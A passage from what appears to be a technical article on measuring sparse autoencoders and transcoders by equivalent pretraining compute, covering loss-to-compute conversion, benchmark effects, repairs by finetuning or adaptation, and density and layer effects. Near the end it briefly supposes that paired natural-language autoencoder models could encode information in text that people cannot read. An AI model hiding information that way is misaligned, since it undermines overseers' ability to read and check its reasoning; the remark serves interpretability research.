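| Equivalent compute fraction | 10% | 8.0% to 26.9% |

The upper end of Goodfire's range comes from giving the unimportant subcomponents random strengths. When they are removed altogether, the range is 8.0% to 11.8%, which is not clearly better than 10% even at face value.

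Describing the comparison as "one layer against a whole model" overstates the difference in difficulty, though it's hard to say by how much. Goodfire's best argument is that it replaced parts of every layer, so errors in each layer feed into the next, whereas OpenAI introduced errors at only one point. But each layer in Goodfire's model still adds its output to an exact copy of the residual stream before it, and the token embeddings enter the stream unaltered. OpenAI's autoencoder had to rebuild the entire stream, including the parts that later layers would otherwise have received directly from earlier ones. Goodfire also left the embedding matrix alone, which holds about 58% of the parameters in a model this small.

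The difference in training objective favours Goodfire. Its method adjusts the subcomponents to keep the predictions unchanged, which is nearly what the score measures. OpenAI trained its autoencoder only to copy activations. An autoencoder trained to preserve GPT-4's predictions would probably have scored higher.

The difference in scale also favours Goodfire. Under the rounded Chinchilla law, a loss increase of 0.1 nats is equivalent to cutting pretraining compute to 58% for a compute-optimal model with Goodfire's budget, but to 3% for one with GPT-4's budget. GPT-4's real curve seems to have been steeper than this law implies, so these figures exaggerate the contrast. Still, the same percentage generally corresponds to a smaller loss increase in a larger model.

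The one problem the footnote mentions, compute optimality, probably put Goodfire at a disadvantage. Its model was trained far past the compute-optimal point, and the ladder calculation above suggests that this lowered its scores by a factor of two or three. The effect for GPT-4 is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or number of training tokens. The two percentages do not show which method is better, because there are large corrections in both directions and several numbers are missing for one of them.

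Testing both methods on one subject model would avoid most of these problems. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, not sparse autoencoders, to replace their model's four MLP layers, and compared the loss increases directly with those from their own method. Their method increased the loss less at the same sparsity when each method used its standard training objective. When they matched the objectives, their method no longer had a consistent lead, though it was more robust than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

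## Whether equal loss means an equal model

With the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 has the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This does not show that the latents capture a tenth of what GPT-4 has learned, or that they capture everything the other model has learned, because two very different systems can reach the same average loss for different reasons. The spliced model still has all of GPT-4's weights, and the facts and skills stored in them. Its lower layers compute the same activations as before, and the autoencoder only has to pass the results on to the upper layers. The model trained with less compute has different weights throughout.

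### A tenth of the compute and a tenth of the knowledge

Returns to compute diminish quickly, so an equivalent compute of 10% does not mean that the model has lost 90% of its knowledge. Under the rounded Chinchilla law, increasing compute from a millionth of Chinchilla's to the full amount lowers a compute-optimal model's loss by about 1.8 nats. The first tenfold increase accounts for 34% of that improvement and the last for 6%, so a model with a tenth of the compute has 94% of it. If the improvement is measured from uniform guessing over 32,000 tokens instead, that model has almost 99% of it.

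The same spliced model could therefore score 10%, 94% or 99%, depending on the measure, and none of these percentages is a count of facts or features.

There is a good argument that 94% is too generous. Most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted with little knowledge, so an ability that matters only occasionally has little effect on the average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand and raises the probability of the correct token there from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average falls by only 0.0045. About two dozen such abilities would account for the whole 0.106-nat reduction from Chinchilla's last tenfold increase in compute. Weak and strong models both handle grammar and common phrases, so much of a strong model's advantage may come from the few tokens that require more knowledge. Leo Gao's guess on the Alignment Forum about GPT-2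 and GPT-4 rested on the same idea.

Benchmark scores give this argument some support. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with and without an autoencoder on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%.

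| Subject model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The 2B model loses 21% of its margin over guessing on MMLU. One of the autoencoders that Chen and colleagues trained for this model raised its loss by about 0.12 nats, or 5%. If the autoencoder behind the benchmark scores was similar, exam performance fell by a much larger percentage than loss rose. But the 27B model loses only 3% of its margin on MMLU, and 11% on HellaSwag. The harm depends on the model and the task, and no fixed ratio of added nats to lost ability fits all six comparisons.

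Equivalent compute gives the final reductions in loss more weight than loss recovered does, which is an advantage for strong models. But it weights those reductions by the compute needed to achieve them, which may not match how much the resulting abilities matter.

### Equal loss in ordinary models

For language models trained in the usual way on the same data, equal loss is a good guide to equal performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured each model's loss on two bodies of text, $x$ and $y$, and found that the two losses follow a shifted power law:

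$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the irreducible losses on the two texts, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. When $y$ is a benchmark, the loss is computed only on the correct answer, given the question.

They then changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made little or no difference. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a model with a very different architecture, barely moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform very similarly on downstream tests.

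This supports half of the inference. For a model from the subject model's own ladder, trained with less compute, loss is a good guide to performance elsewhere. But the layers of all these models were trained together, with no reconstruction inserted afterwards. It is an open question whether a spliced model stays on the same curve relating loss to performance elsewhere, and the answer may depend on the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on a narrow body of text could harm performance in some domains far more than in others, much as a change of pretraining data moves the curve.

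Equal loss does not guarantee high accuracy, even for models on the scaling curve. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the power law. Accuracy depends on whether the correct answer gets a higher score than the wrong ones, so the loss can improve for a long time before the accuracy does.

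### How the errors could differ

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in where that loss occurs. For example, a model trained with less compute could be slightly worse than the subject model on everything, while most of the spliced model's added loss could come from text in other languages.

| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Subject model | Cheaper model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
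| English web pages | 80% | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| Code | 10% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Other languages | 10% | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Average loss | 100% | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both models would get the same equivalent compute fraction. An English-speaking user would prefer the spliced model, but someone translating documents would much prefer the one pretrained with less compute. This pattern is plausible because Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope autoencoders degrade the model most on multilingual text.

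Two models with equal loss can also differ on individual tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared Gemma Scope autoencoders of different widths on the same tokens. The size of a small autoencoder's error on a token predicted the size of a larger one's error well, so contexts that are difficult for a small autoencoder mostly stay difficult as latents are added. There is no obvious reason why these should be the contexts where a model with less training does badly.

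A model with spliced-in reconstructions can also have a respectable loss score and still fail at a task. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained autoencoders on a model that takes both images and text. Their loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline, was fairly competitive with results for language-only models. But when the researchers spliced in the reconstructions at every token position, accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks fell almost to chance, and the model stopped giving coherent responses. They suspect the cause was the training text, which was mainly image captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks consist of complex multiple-choice questions. Zero ablation probably inflated the loss score, but a loss measured on captions would not have revealed the problem however the score was calculated.

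The spliced-in loss can also be lower than the clean loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose which layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reconstruct for each token, from layers 3 to 11. With 64 active latents, the loss was 0.20 nats below the original model's, so the typical probability of the correct token was 22% higher. An ordinary TopK autoencoder at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10 nats. They argue that their reconstruction removes parts of the activation irrelevant to the prediction. *Prisma* suggests a similar explanation for its vision models, where the improvement in one set of autoencoders was larger in later layers.

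For the language-model result, Zeng and colleagues choose a layer by calculating how strongly each layer's activation supports the token that actually comes next, so the method needs the correct token in advance. They correctly point out that the activation depends only on the earlier text, but the choice of where to insert the reconstruction could still reveal the correct token. Whether or not it does, the equivalent compute fraction would be above 100%, and this could not mean that the latents capture more than all of the subject model's computation.

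### Testing the two models directly

A direct test would compare the subject model with both the spliced model and a model trained with less compute that has the same loss as the spliced one. Pythia-6.9B with Delisle and Tan's autoencoder and the unmodified Pythia-1.4B already form a suitable pair, since their losses on Wikipedia text are nearly equal.

The first comparison to make is the KL divergence of each model's predictions from those of Pythia-6.9B. Let $p$ be the subject model's probabilities, $q$ the other model's, and $p^*$ the true frequencies of the next token. The expected loss increase at one position is the sum of $p^*(v)\ln(p(v)/q(v))$ over the vocabulary. Subtracting it from the KL divergence leaves

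$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) - \Delta = \sum_v \big(p(v)-p^*(v)\big)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $q$ gives less probability than $p$ to tokens the subject model overrates, and more to tokens it underrates. If two models have the same loss, the one with the lower KL divergence is the more faithful copy of the subject model. The other corrects more of the subject model's mistakes but also adds more of its own.

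For the Gemma autoencoder on Neuronpedia, the KL divergence and the loss increase were almost equal, so the two effects nearly cancel. For a model trained with less compute, the KL divergence could be larger or smaller than the loss increase. That model was trained separately, so it may make different mistakes from the original model, but it may also make the same ones because it learned from the same data.

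Task scores are needed as well, because KL divergence is also an average. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) compares three pairs of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with one in each pair trained ordinarily and the other trained with a modified objective. The modified autoencoders gave 1.0% to 2.6% lower KL divergence on web text. But with them spliced in, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on prompts that ask which of two named people is receiving something. Researchers should therefore compare losses by domain and scores on several tasks, and check whether the spliced model and the model pretrained with less compute fail on the same questions.

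The Gemma results allow a crude version of the task comparison. The spliced 27B model scores 61.0% on HellaSwag and the untouched 9B model scores 61.2%, a difference within the standard errors of about 0.5 points. On MMLU the spliced model is slightly ahead, at 70.9% against 70.0%. The two models look similar on these benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues did not match their losses and Google trained the two sizes with different methods.

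### Missing information or disrupted layers

The spliced-in loss can be high because the reconstruction lacks information that the later layers need, or because it contains that information in a form those layers were not trained to use. A model pretrained with less compute does not have the second problem, since its layers were trained together. The equivalent compute fraction expresses both problems as missing pretraining.

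The spliced-in loss can rise even when the activation vectors keep all their information. Suppose someone applies the same rotation to every vector. Anyone who knows the rotation can reverse it, so no information is lost. Deshpande proves a version of this for linear readouts, which are simple formulas that predict some quantity from an activation. Readouts fitted to the rotated vectors make exactly the same predictions as readouts fitted to the originals. But the subject model's later layers are frozen and would receive vectors that point in the wrong directions. The spliced-in loss would probably be close to that of uniform guessing, or worse, and the equivalent compute close to zero.

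An early experiment seemed to show that real autoencoders have a problem like this. In Wes Gurnee's 2024 study of GPT-2 small, described earlier, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with reconstructions as with random points at the same distance, and correcting the length of the reconstructed vectors did not eliminate the difference. If the same held for GPT-4, the 10% figure would partly reflect unusually harmful errors, and an autoencoder with equally large but more ordinary errors would score much higher.

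The random points were too easy a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly points where they hardly vary and later layers hardly respond. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment on about two million tokens with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the size of the reconstruction error. These errors generally did about as much damage as the reconstructions. The damage was almost equal at layer 6, but the result varied considerably between layers.

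*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers moved an activation gradually towards a target and recorded the step at which the effect on the model grew fastest. This was about step 41 when the target was another real activation, about 41.5 when it was that activation's reconstruction, and 52.5 when it was random. The later layers of GPT-2 therefore respond to reconstructions much as they do to real activations, apart from a small, systematic shift.

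These results weaken the case that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful for their size. They do not show how much of the loss increase comes from disruption, because a realistic error of the same size can also remove information, disrupt the later layers, or both.

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error vector, and it predicted about half of the error. This suggests that the autoencoders consistently fail to reproduce certain directions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are also about 10% too short, but this explains only part of the predictable error. Adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts contribute to the added loss.

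*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in the middle layers it tested most closely, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about constant as autoencoders grew wider at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, adding latents will not remove all of the damage, which agrees with the floor in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4. The *Dark Matter* paper's journal abstract also proposes a category of "introduced error". If an autoencoder adds content that was not in the activation, the later layers may be reacting to false information rather than lacking true information.

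### Adapting the later layers to the autoencoder

One way to separate disruption from missing information is to let the later layers adjust. Chen and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of further training. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

$A$ and $B$ have few entries, so the correction can change the matrix only in a limited number of directions. The researchers inserted a frozen Gemma Scope autoencoder and used 15 million tokens from the Pile to train corrections in the layers after it. They trained these corrections to bring the spliced model's predictions as close as possible to the original model's, then measured the loss on a million held-out tokens.

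Changing the layers after the autoencoder removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase in most of the settings tested. Every text still produced exactly the same latents and reconstructions, because the autoencoder and the layers before it had not changed. In the earlier worked example, an increase of 0.105 nats gives an equivalent compute fraction of 10% on the Chinchilla curve. Removing 30% to 55% of that increase would raise the fraction to between 19% and 32%. The fraction can thus double or triple without any change in the latents, because it depends on how well the later layers can use the reconstruction as well as on what the reconstruction contains.

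Adapting only the first layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. This would be expected if the main problem were a systematic distortion that a single layer can learn to reverse. However, 37% of tokens had a higher loss after adaptation than before.

The effect is much larger when several layers have autoencoders. With five inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, a short course of adaptation reduced the loss from 9.88 nats to 2.94. With fifteen, it reduced the loss from 11.00 to 5.78. This recovery doesn't show how much of the information the model needs survived in the original reconstructions, because the researchers also adapted the layers before and between the autoencoders in these runs. The model may have learned to produce activations that are easier to encode.

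*ReSAE* (2026) replaces four layers of Pythia-1.4B, either reconstructing each layer from its clean activation or letting the earlier replacements affect the later ones. The second arrangement is harder because the later autoencoders must encode activations that have already changed. With clean inputs and 320 active latents, the best loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the original model. Anyone reporting a compute figure for a model with several autoencoders should therefore state which arrangement they used. Sequential replacement measures a working substitute for the model, while clean inputs prevent errors from compounding across autoencoders.

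### Recovery that is really new learning

The adapted layers may learn new things during adaptation, so the loss that adaptation removes is not a clean measure of disruption. If a reconstruction omits a fact about a sentence, the adapted layers may learn to guess it from other words or from what is common in the Pile. The predictions would then improve even though the reconstruction still lacked the fact. With enough training, the upper layers could become a new language model that takes latents as its input. Its loss would then measure what a model can learn to do with the latents rather than how the subject model uses its activations.

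The adapted model may have learned something new. When Chen and colleagues removed the autoencoder but kept the corrections, the adapted model often did better than the original. Gemma 2 2B rose from 49.3% to 50.0% on MMLU and from 55.0% to 56.0% on HellaSwag. If the corrections only compensated for imperfect reconstructions, they should not help once the autoencoder is removed. However, most of the gains are within one or two standard errors, and Gemma 2 9B fell on MMLU from 70.0% to 68.8%.

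Two other findings suggest that new learning plays a minor part. The researchers estimate that the adaptation used about a ten-millionth as much training as the 2B model's pretraining. The adaptation also brought the activations in later layers slightly closer to those of the original model. If the adapted layers had found a completely different way to reach the same predictions, those activations would probably have moved further away.

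A few checks would help to tell repair from learning:

- Measure the adapted model's loss without the autoencoder. If it is lower than the original clean loss, the corrections have taught the model something about the text.
- Test on text unlike the adaptation data. A general repair should carry over to code or other languages better than facts picked up from the Pile.
- Plot the recovery against the number of training tokens. A simple distortion should disappear quickly, while new learning should continue. The adapters had not finished improving after 15 million tokens, which leaves both possibilities open.

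Whether to count disruption depends on what the figure is for. Someone measuring how much information the latents hold should try to remove it, since it makes the latents look worse than they are. But there is a reason to leave it in when the goal is an accurate account of the original model. The later layers are part of that model, and a reconstruction they cannot use is not a faithful substitute for the activation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some interpretability work. An adapted result should therefore be labeled and appear alongside the frozen one.

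### Changing the autoencoder instead

The same repair is possible without changing the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M in the ordinary way, then spent the last 25 million tokens training them to keep both the reconstruction error small and the spliced model's predictions close to the original model's. This short finetune removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase, about as much as using both objectives throughout.

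Finetuning changes what the latents represent, so some of its benefit could come from keeping information that matters more for the predictions. But Karvonen's other experiments point towards a simpler problem. In one of them, the autoencoder stayed frozen and a small linear map adjusted its output:

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

The map receives only the reconstruction at that token, so it cannot restore anything specific to the original activation that the reconstruction has lost. It still achieved about 60% of the finetune's improvement. Adding the map after the finetune gave almost no further gain, and combining the finetune with low-rank adaptation of the language model also helped little. Karvonen concludes that these methods mostly correct the same error, one common in autoencoders trained only on reconstruction. Even a rank-2 correction to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half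 the benefit.

The table applies these improvements to the worked example, where the unrepaired autoencoder scores 10%. The range for the linear map is a rough estimate that applies the 60% from one Gemma autoencoder to the whole range for finetuning.

| Repair | What changes | Loss increase removed | Equivalent compute fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0% | 10% |
| Linear map after the autoencoder | form of the reconstruction | about 12–30% | 13–19% |
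| Short finetune | autoencoder | 20–50% | 15–29% |
| Low-rank adaptation | later layers | 30–55% | 19–32% |

Gao and colleagues describe no such repair for the GPT-4 autoencoder. If GPT-4's later layers had the same kind of correctable problem, the 10% figure is lower than what those layers could have reached with the same latents after a small adjustment. The size of the gap is unknown, because the experiments above used much smaller models and other reference curves would give different numbers.

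A better compute figure does not guarantee better latents. Karvonen also tested autoencoders trained with both objectives from the start. These had losses close to those of the finetuned autoencoders but scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including tests of whether changing selected latents affects one concept without affecting others. The short finetune raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. Two autoencoders can therefore leave the subject model with nearly the same equivalent compute but have quite different features.

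### Readouts that can adjust and layers that cannot

Deshpande's main experiment tested recoverable information and the frozen model's behaviour on the same autoencoders. To test recoverable information, it measured how well linear readouts performed after being refitted to the reconstructed vectors. Refitting lets each readout adjust to a change of form, so any remaining drop in performance is closer to a measure of missing information. The subject model's later layers are frozen and cannot adjust in this way.

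Reconstructions with the same error can preserve different readouts. Deshpande constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same number of active latents, each of which preserves a quantity that the other distorts. The modified training objective therefore penalises changes in the refitted readouts as well as reconstruction error. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token, it reduced the distortion of the readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

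The frozen model gained much less from this. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell by at most 2.6%, and accuracy on the name-choosing task got worse. A reconstruction can therefore preserve more linearly recoverable information without preserving much more of what the existing later layers need. Equivalent compute would barely reflect the improvement in the readouts, because it depends entirely on the frozen model's predictions.

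## Comparing autoencoders by equivalent compute

An equivalent compute fraction describes one autoencoder in one subject model under one test, so two fractions can rank autoencoders only if nearly everything else matches. The subject model, the layer and site, the number of places replaced, the evaluation text and the reference curve should be the same. The autoencoders should also have equal or very similar L0 and number of latents (width). The comparison between GPT-4 and Goodfire's model met almost none of these conditions.

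Yin and colleagues come close to this standard when they fine-tune public autoencoders. They compare each fine-tuned autoencoder with the original at the same layer and width on the same text, and the fine-tuned one uses at most 1% more active latents.

When researchers can't match L0, they can still compare two autoencoders if one is sparser and also raises the loss less. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents each, a ReLU autoencoder with 44 active latents raises the loss by 0.728 nats, while a TopK autoencoder with 40 raises it by 0.339. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, with smaller models at Pythia-160M's ratio of tokens to parameters as the reference, the compute fractions are about 3% for the ReLU autoencoder and 14% for the TopK one. If the denser autoencoder had the higher fraction, these two results would not show which design is better. In that case, it is better to train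 each design at several sparsities and compare the curves of fraction against L0.

### How a denser code raises the score

The easiest way for an autoencoder to score 100% is to copy its input exactly. For a residual stream of 768 numbers, a TopK autoencoder can do this with 768 active latents out of a dictionary of 1,536, with one latent for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number. The language model's loss is then the same with the autoencoder spliced in as without it, but the latents are no easier to interpret than the original numbers, because each one is just the positive or negative part of one of those numbers.

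Real autoencoders approach this case gradually. The table uses the same reference as above to convert the loss increases that Yin and colleagues measured for TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents into fractions of pretraining compute. As in the earlier Pythia example, the fractions are only illustrative. A latent counts as alive if it was active at least once in about four million tokens.

| L0 | Latents alive | Share of live latents active on a token | Equivalent compute fraction |
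|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 1% | 14% |
| 80 | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 4% | 44% |
| 320 | 66.3% | 12% | 77% |
| 640 | 23.3% | 67% | 93% |

The last autoencoder has the best score and is hardly sparse at all. Only about 950 of its latents ever activate, and two thirds of those are active on a typical token. (Fine-tuning brought all 4,096 back to life, but each token still used about 640 of them.)

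Gao and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 small by measuring how often the 768 densest latents were active. They reasoned that an autoencoder could learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance, and that this solution might become competitive as $k$ approaches the width of the residual stream. Dense solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$. At that point the latents looked noticeably less interpretable, and removing a single latent had a less sparse effect on the model's output.

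Below that range, though, raising the number of active latents, $k$, made the latents better at matching features the researchers expected to find and made their effects sparser, but explanations based on token patterns got worse. Explanation scores can also mislead when a large share of the latents is active. Autoencoders with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at a time, scored well on one such test because describing when a latent is active is trivial if it is active nearly all the time.

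Even at a fixed L0, widening an autoencoder can improve its score without making it more interpretable. In the limiting case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent reconstructs every activation perfectly, because it has a latent for every possible vector. This dictionary is as sparse as possible, but it is only a lookup table, with no structure to interpret.

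At ordinary widths the effect is smaller but still large. Choosing 20 latents out of 4,096 conveys about 179 bits, and choosing 20 out of 65,536 conveys about 259, before counting the latents' values. In Pythia-160M, that sixteenfold increase in width at an L0 of 20 reduces the added loss from 0.521 to 0.276 nats and raises the equivalent fraction of pretraining compute from 6% to 19%. Some of this is probably real improvement, since Gao and colleagues found that wider autoencoders were generally better on their other measures too, but the fraction alone can't show how much.

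### Layers and sites

An autoencoder's score also depends on where in the model it is inserted. In Gao and colleagues' sweep of GPT-2 small, the loss increase grew with depth, even in the last layers, where the reconstruction error fell. Yin and colleagues' measurements of a public set of ReLU autoencoders for the same model follow this trend, though not at every layer. The loss increase is 0.021 nats at the input to the first layer and 0.243 at the input to the last. L0 rises from 13 to 60 over the same range, but a higher L0 should reduce the loss increase, so it can't explain the trend.

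A researcher who picked the layer with the best fraction would therefore choose an early layer of GPT-2 small. The residual stream there holds little more than the current token's identity and position, so a good dictionary for it mostly describes the vocabulary.

This pattern does not hold for every model. He et al. trained autoencoders on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. For the residual stream and the MLP outputs, the damage was small in layers 0 and 1, greatest in layers 2 to 4, and gradually smaller in later layers. They suggest that features mix more strongly in those early layers.

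He and colleagues also ranked the sites differently. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, reconstructing attention outputs did the most damage, whereas Lieberum and colleagues had found the residual stream worst in Gemma 2. The two projects used different models and training text, so it's hard to say which difference explains the change in ranking. Either way, no fixed correction will convert a fraction at one site into a fraction at another. He and colleagues also found that for attention outputs, dictionaries with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0.

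### Several layers at once

The compute fractions for autoencoders on separate layers generally can't be multiplied to get the fraction for using them together, because the result depends on how their loss increases combine. In the Chinchilla example, a loss increase of 0.05 nats gives a fraction of about 30%, so multiplying the fractions for two such autoencoders would give 9%. If their loss increases add up, the total is 0.10 nats and the fraction is 11%. If the second autoencoder loses only information that the first has already lost, the fraction stays at 30%.

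The true figure can also be far below 9%, because the second autoencoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. When Chen and colleagues inserted five autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose to 9.88 nats before any adaptation, which is higher than adding up ordinary single-layer increases would predict.

Multiplying the compute fractions for individual layers can give an absurd result. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP of Pythia-160M with a transcoder and found that the model's loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. The model has twelve layers, so if every layer's replacement had the same effect, the product would be 0.25 to the twelfth power, or about 0.00000006, which is less than a hundredth of a single training step. Paulo and Belrose expected that replacing every MLP would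 probably make the model unusable, but measuring the combined effect on loss requires splicing in all the replacements together.

### The same damage in a stronger model

The same loss increase corresponds to a lower fraction of pretraining compute when the subject model is stronger. The table shows this for an increase of 0.05 nats in three models, using a curve with a compute exponent of 0.154. The last two columns are in units of the weakest model's training compute.

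| Clean loss above the irreducible loss | Equivalent compute fraction | Training compute | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 54% | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 nats | 30% | 90 | 28 |
| 0.12 nats | 10% | 10,600 | 1,100 |

To keep the score at 54%, an autoencoder would have to limit the added loss to a tenth of each model's reducible loss, which is 0.025 nats for the second model and 0.012 for the third. Larger models also need wider autoencoders, so a laboratory that kept applying one method to each new model could see its scores fall for years even if the method got no worse.

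Whether the harshness of the equivalent-compute score is a defect depends on what the score is used for. The last small reductions in loss are part of what separates a strong model from a weak one, so a score that heavily penalizes losing them suits someone who wants to understand what the strong model can do.

The percentage score is misleading when people use it to rank methods tested on different models. The third model in the table has the lowest percentage, yet its equivalent compute is about 2,000 times that of the first. Reporting the loss increase and the absolute equivalent compute next to the percentage would prevent most misreadings. When the absolute compute is secret, as with GPT-4, the loss increase matters even more.

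### Scoring the explanations

Even with these precautions, the score doesn't measure interpretability, because an autoencoder with a modest L0 and width could still have latents that nobody can explain. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, which they call explanation reconstruction. They replaced each latent's value with one predicted from an explanation of that latent, decoded the result, spliced it into the language model and measured the loss again.

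Their explanations were short token patterns with wildcards. For each latent, a program took some texts that activated it, found the shortest ending that still did so at half strength or more, and checked which tokens in that ending could be anything. Matching these patterns against new text gives a simulated value $s$ for the latent, whose true value is $a$. They multiplied $s$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

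which is the constant that brings the simulated values closest to the true ones in squared error.

This test penalises explanations that are too broad as well as ones that miss cases. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well on an earlier test that mostly rewards catching every real case, but in this test it would activate the latent in the wrong places and probably raise the loss.

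On GPT-2 small, the patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens alone would. Wider and sparser autoencoders did better under explanation reconstruction. This reverses the incentive in ordinary splicing, where a denser code almost always lowers the loss and so makes the plain score easy to inflate. A reference curve can convert the loss from explanation reconstruction to equivalent compute in the same way as any other loss.

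Paulo and Belrose used English explanations to simulate the activations of a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token. They gave Llama 3 8B a one-sentence explanation of each latent and a passage of text, and had it rate from zero to ten how active the latent should be on the last token. They then rescaled the ratings so that each latent's simulated values had about the same distribution as its real ones, kept the 32 largest, and decoded them.

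| Change to one MLP of Pythia-160M | Matching share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real latents | about 25% |
| Transcoder with every latent simulated | 10–15% |
| MLP output set to zero | similar to the row above |

The explanations therefore added almost nothing, mainly because the simulator activated latents that should have been inactive. Even if it had correctly identified 99% of inactive latents, it would have wrongly activated about 320 per token, ten times the number that should be active. It correctly identified only around 80%.

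The last row also shows that these fractions need a baseline. Pythia-160M keeps 10–15% of its equivalent pretraining compute with the MLP's output removed, so a replacement with a similar score is little better than no MLP at all. The transcoder closes only about a seventh of the gap between that baseline and 100%. The rescaling that Leo Gao and Arthur Conmy discussed therefore matters far more for the MLP than for the residual stream.

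These percentages are rough because the reference models are unfinished checkpoints, and their loss on the prompts used did not fall steadily during training. The simulator also adds uncertainty, since a better one might produce better results from the same explanations.

More recent methods use text as the bottleneck. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic, where they work, considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. One could replace the original activation with the rebuilt one and calculate an equivalent compute fraction, but a high score would be weaker evidence that the text explains the activation than it seems, because the two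 copies might learn to encode information in the text in a way that people can't read.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information, not that it describes what the activation does. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a different training signal to limit the growth of made-up content in such explanations. The two earlier tests are less prone to this problem because their simulators weren't trained to reconstruct activations.

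### Models trained to be interpretable

Another approach is to build a model that is interpretable from the start and measure how much performance is lost. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) place a concept module between a model's last layer and its output. The module decomposes the final activation into a sum of labelled concepts (from a library of more than 33,000), unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. They trained families of models with and without the module on the same data with the same type of schedule, over three orders of magnitude of compute.

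Such pairs allow a compute score without any splicing. If an interpretable model reaches loss $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ with compute $C_{\mathrm{int}}$, and $C_{\mathrm{ord}}(L)$ is the compute at which the ordinary family reaches a loss $L$, the score is

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{ord}}(L_{\mathrm{int}})}{C_{\mathrm{int}}}.$$

A value of 80% would mean that ordinary training needs a fifth less compute for the same loss.

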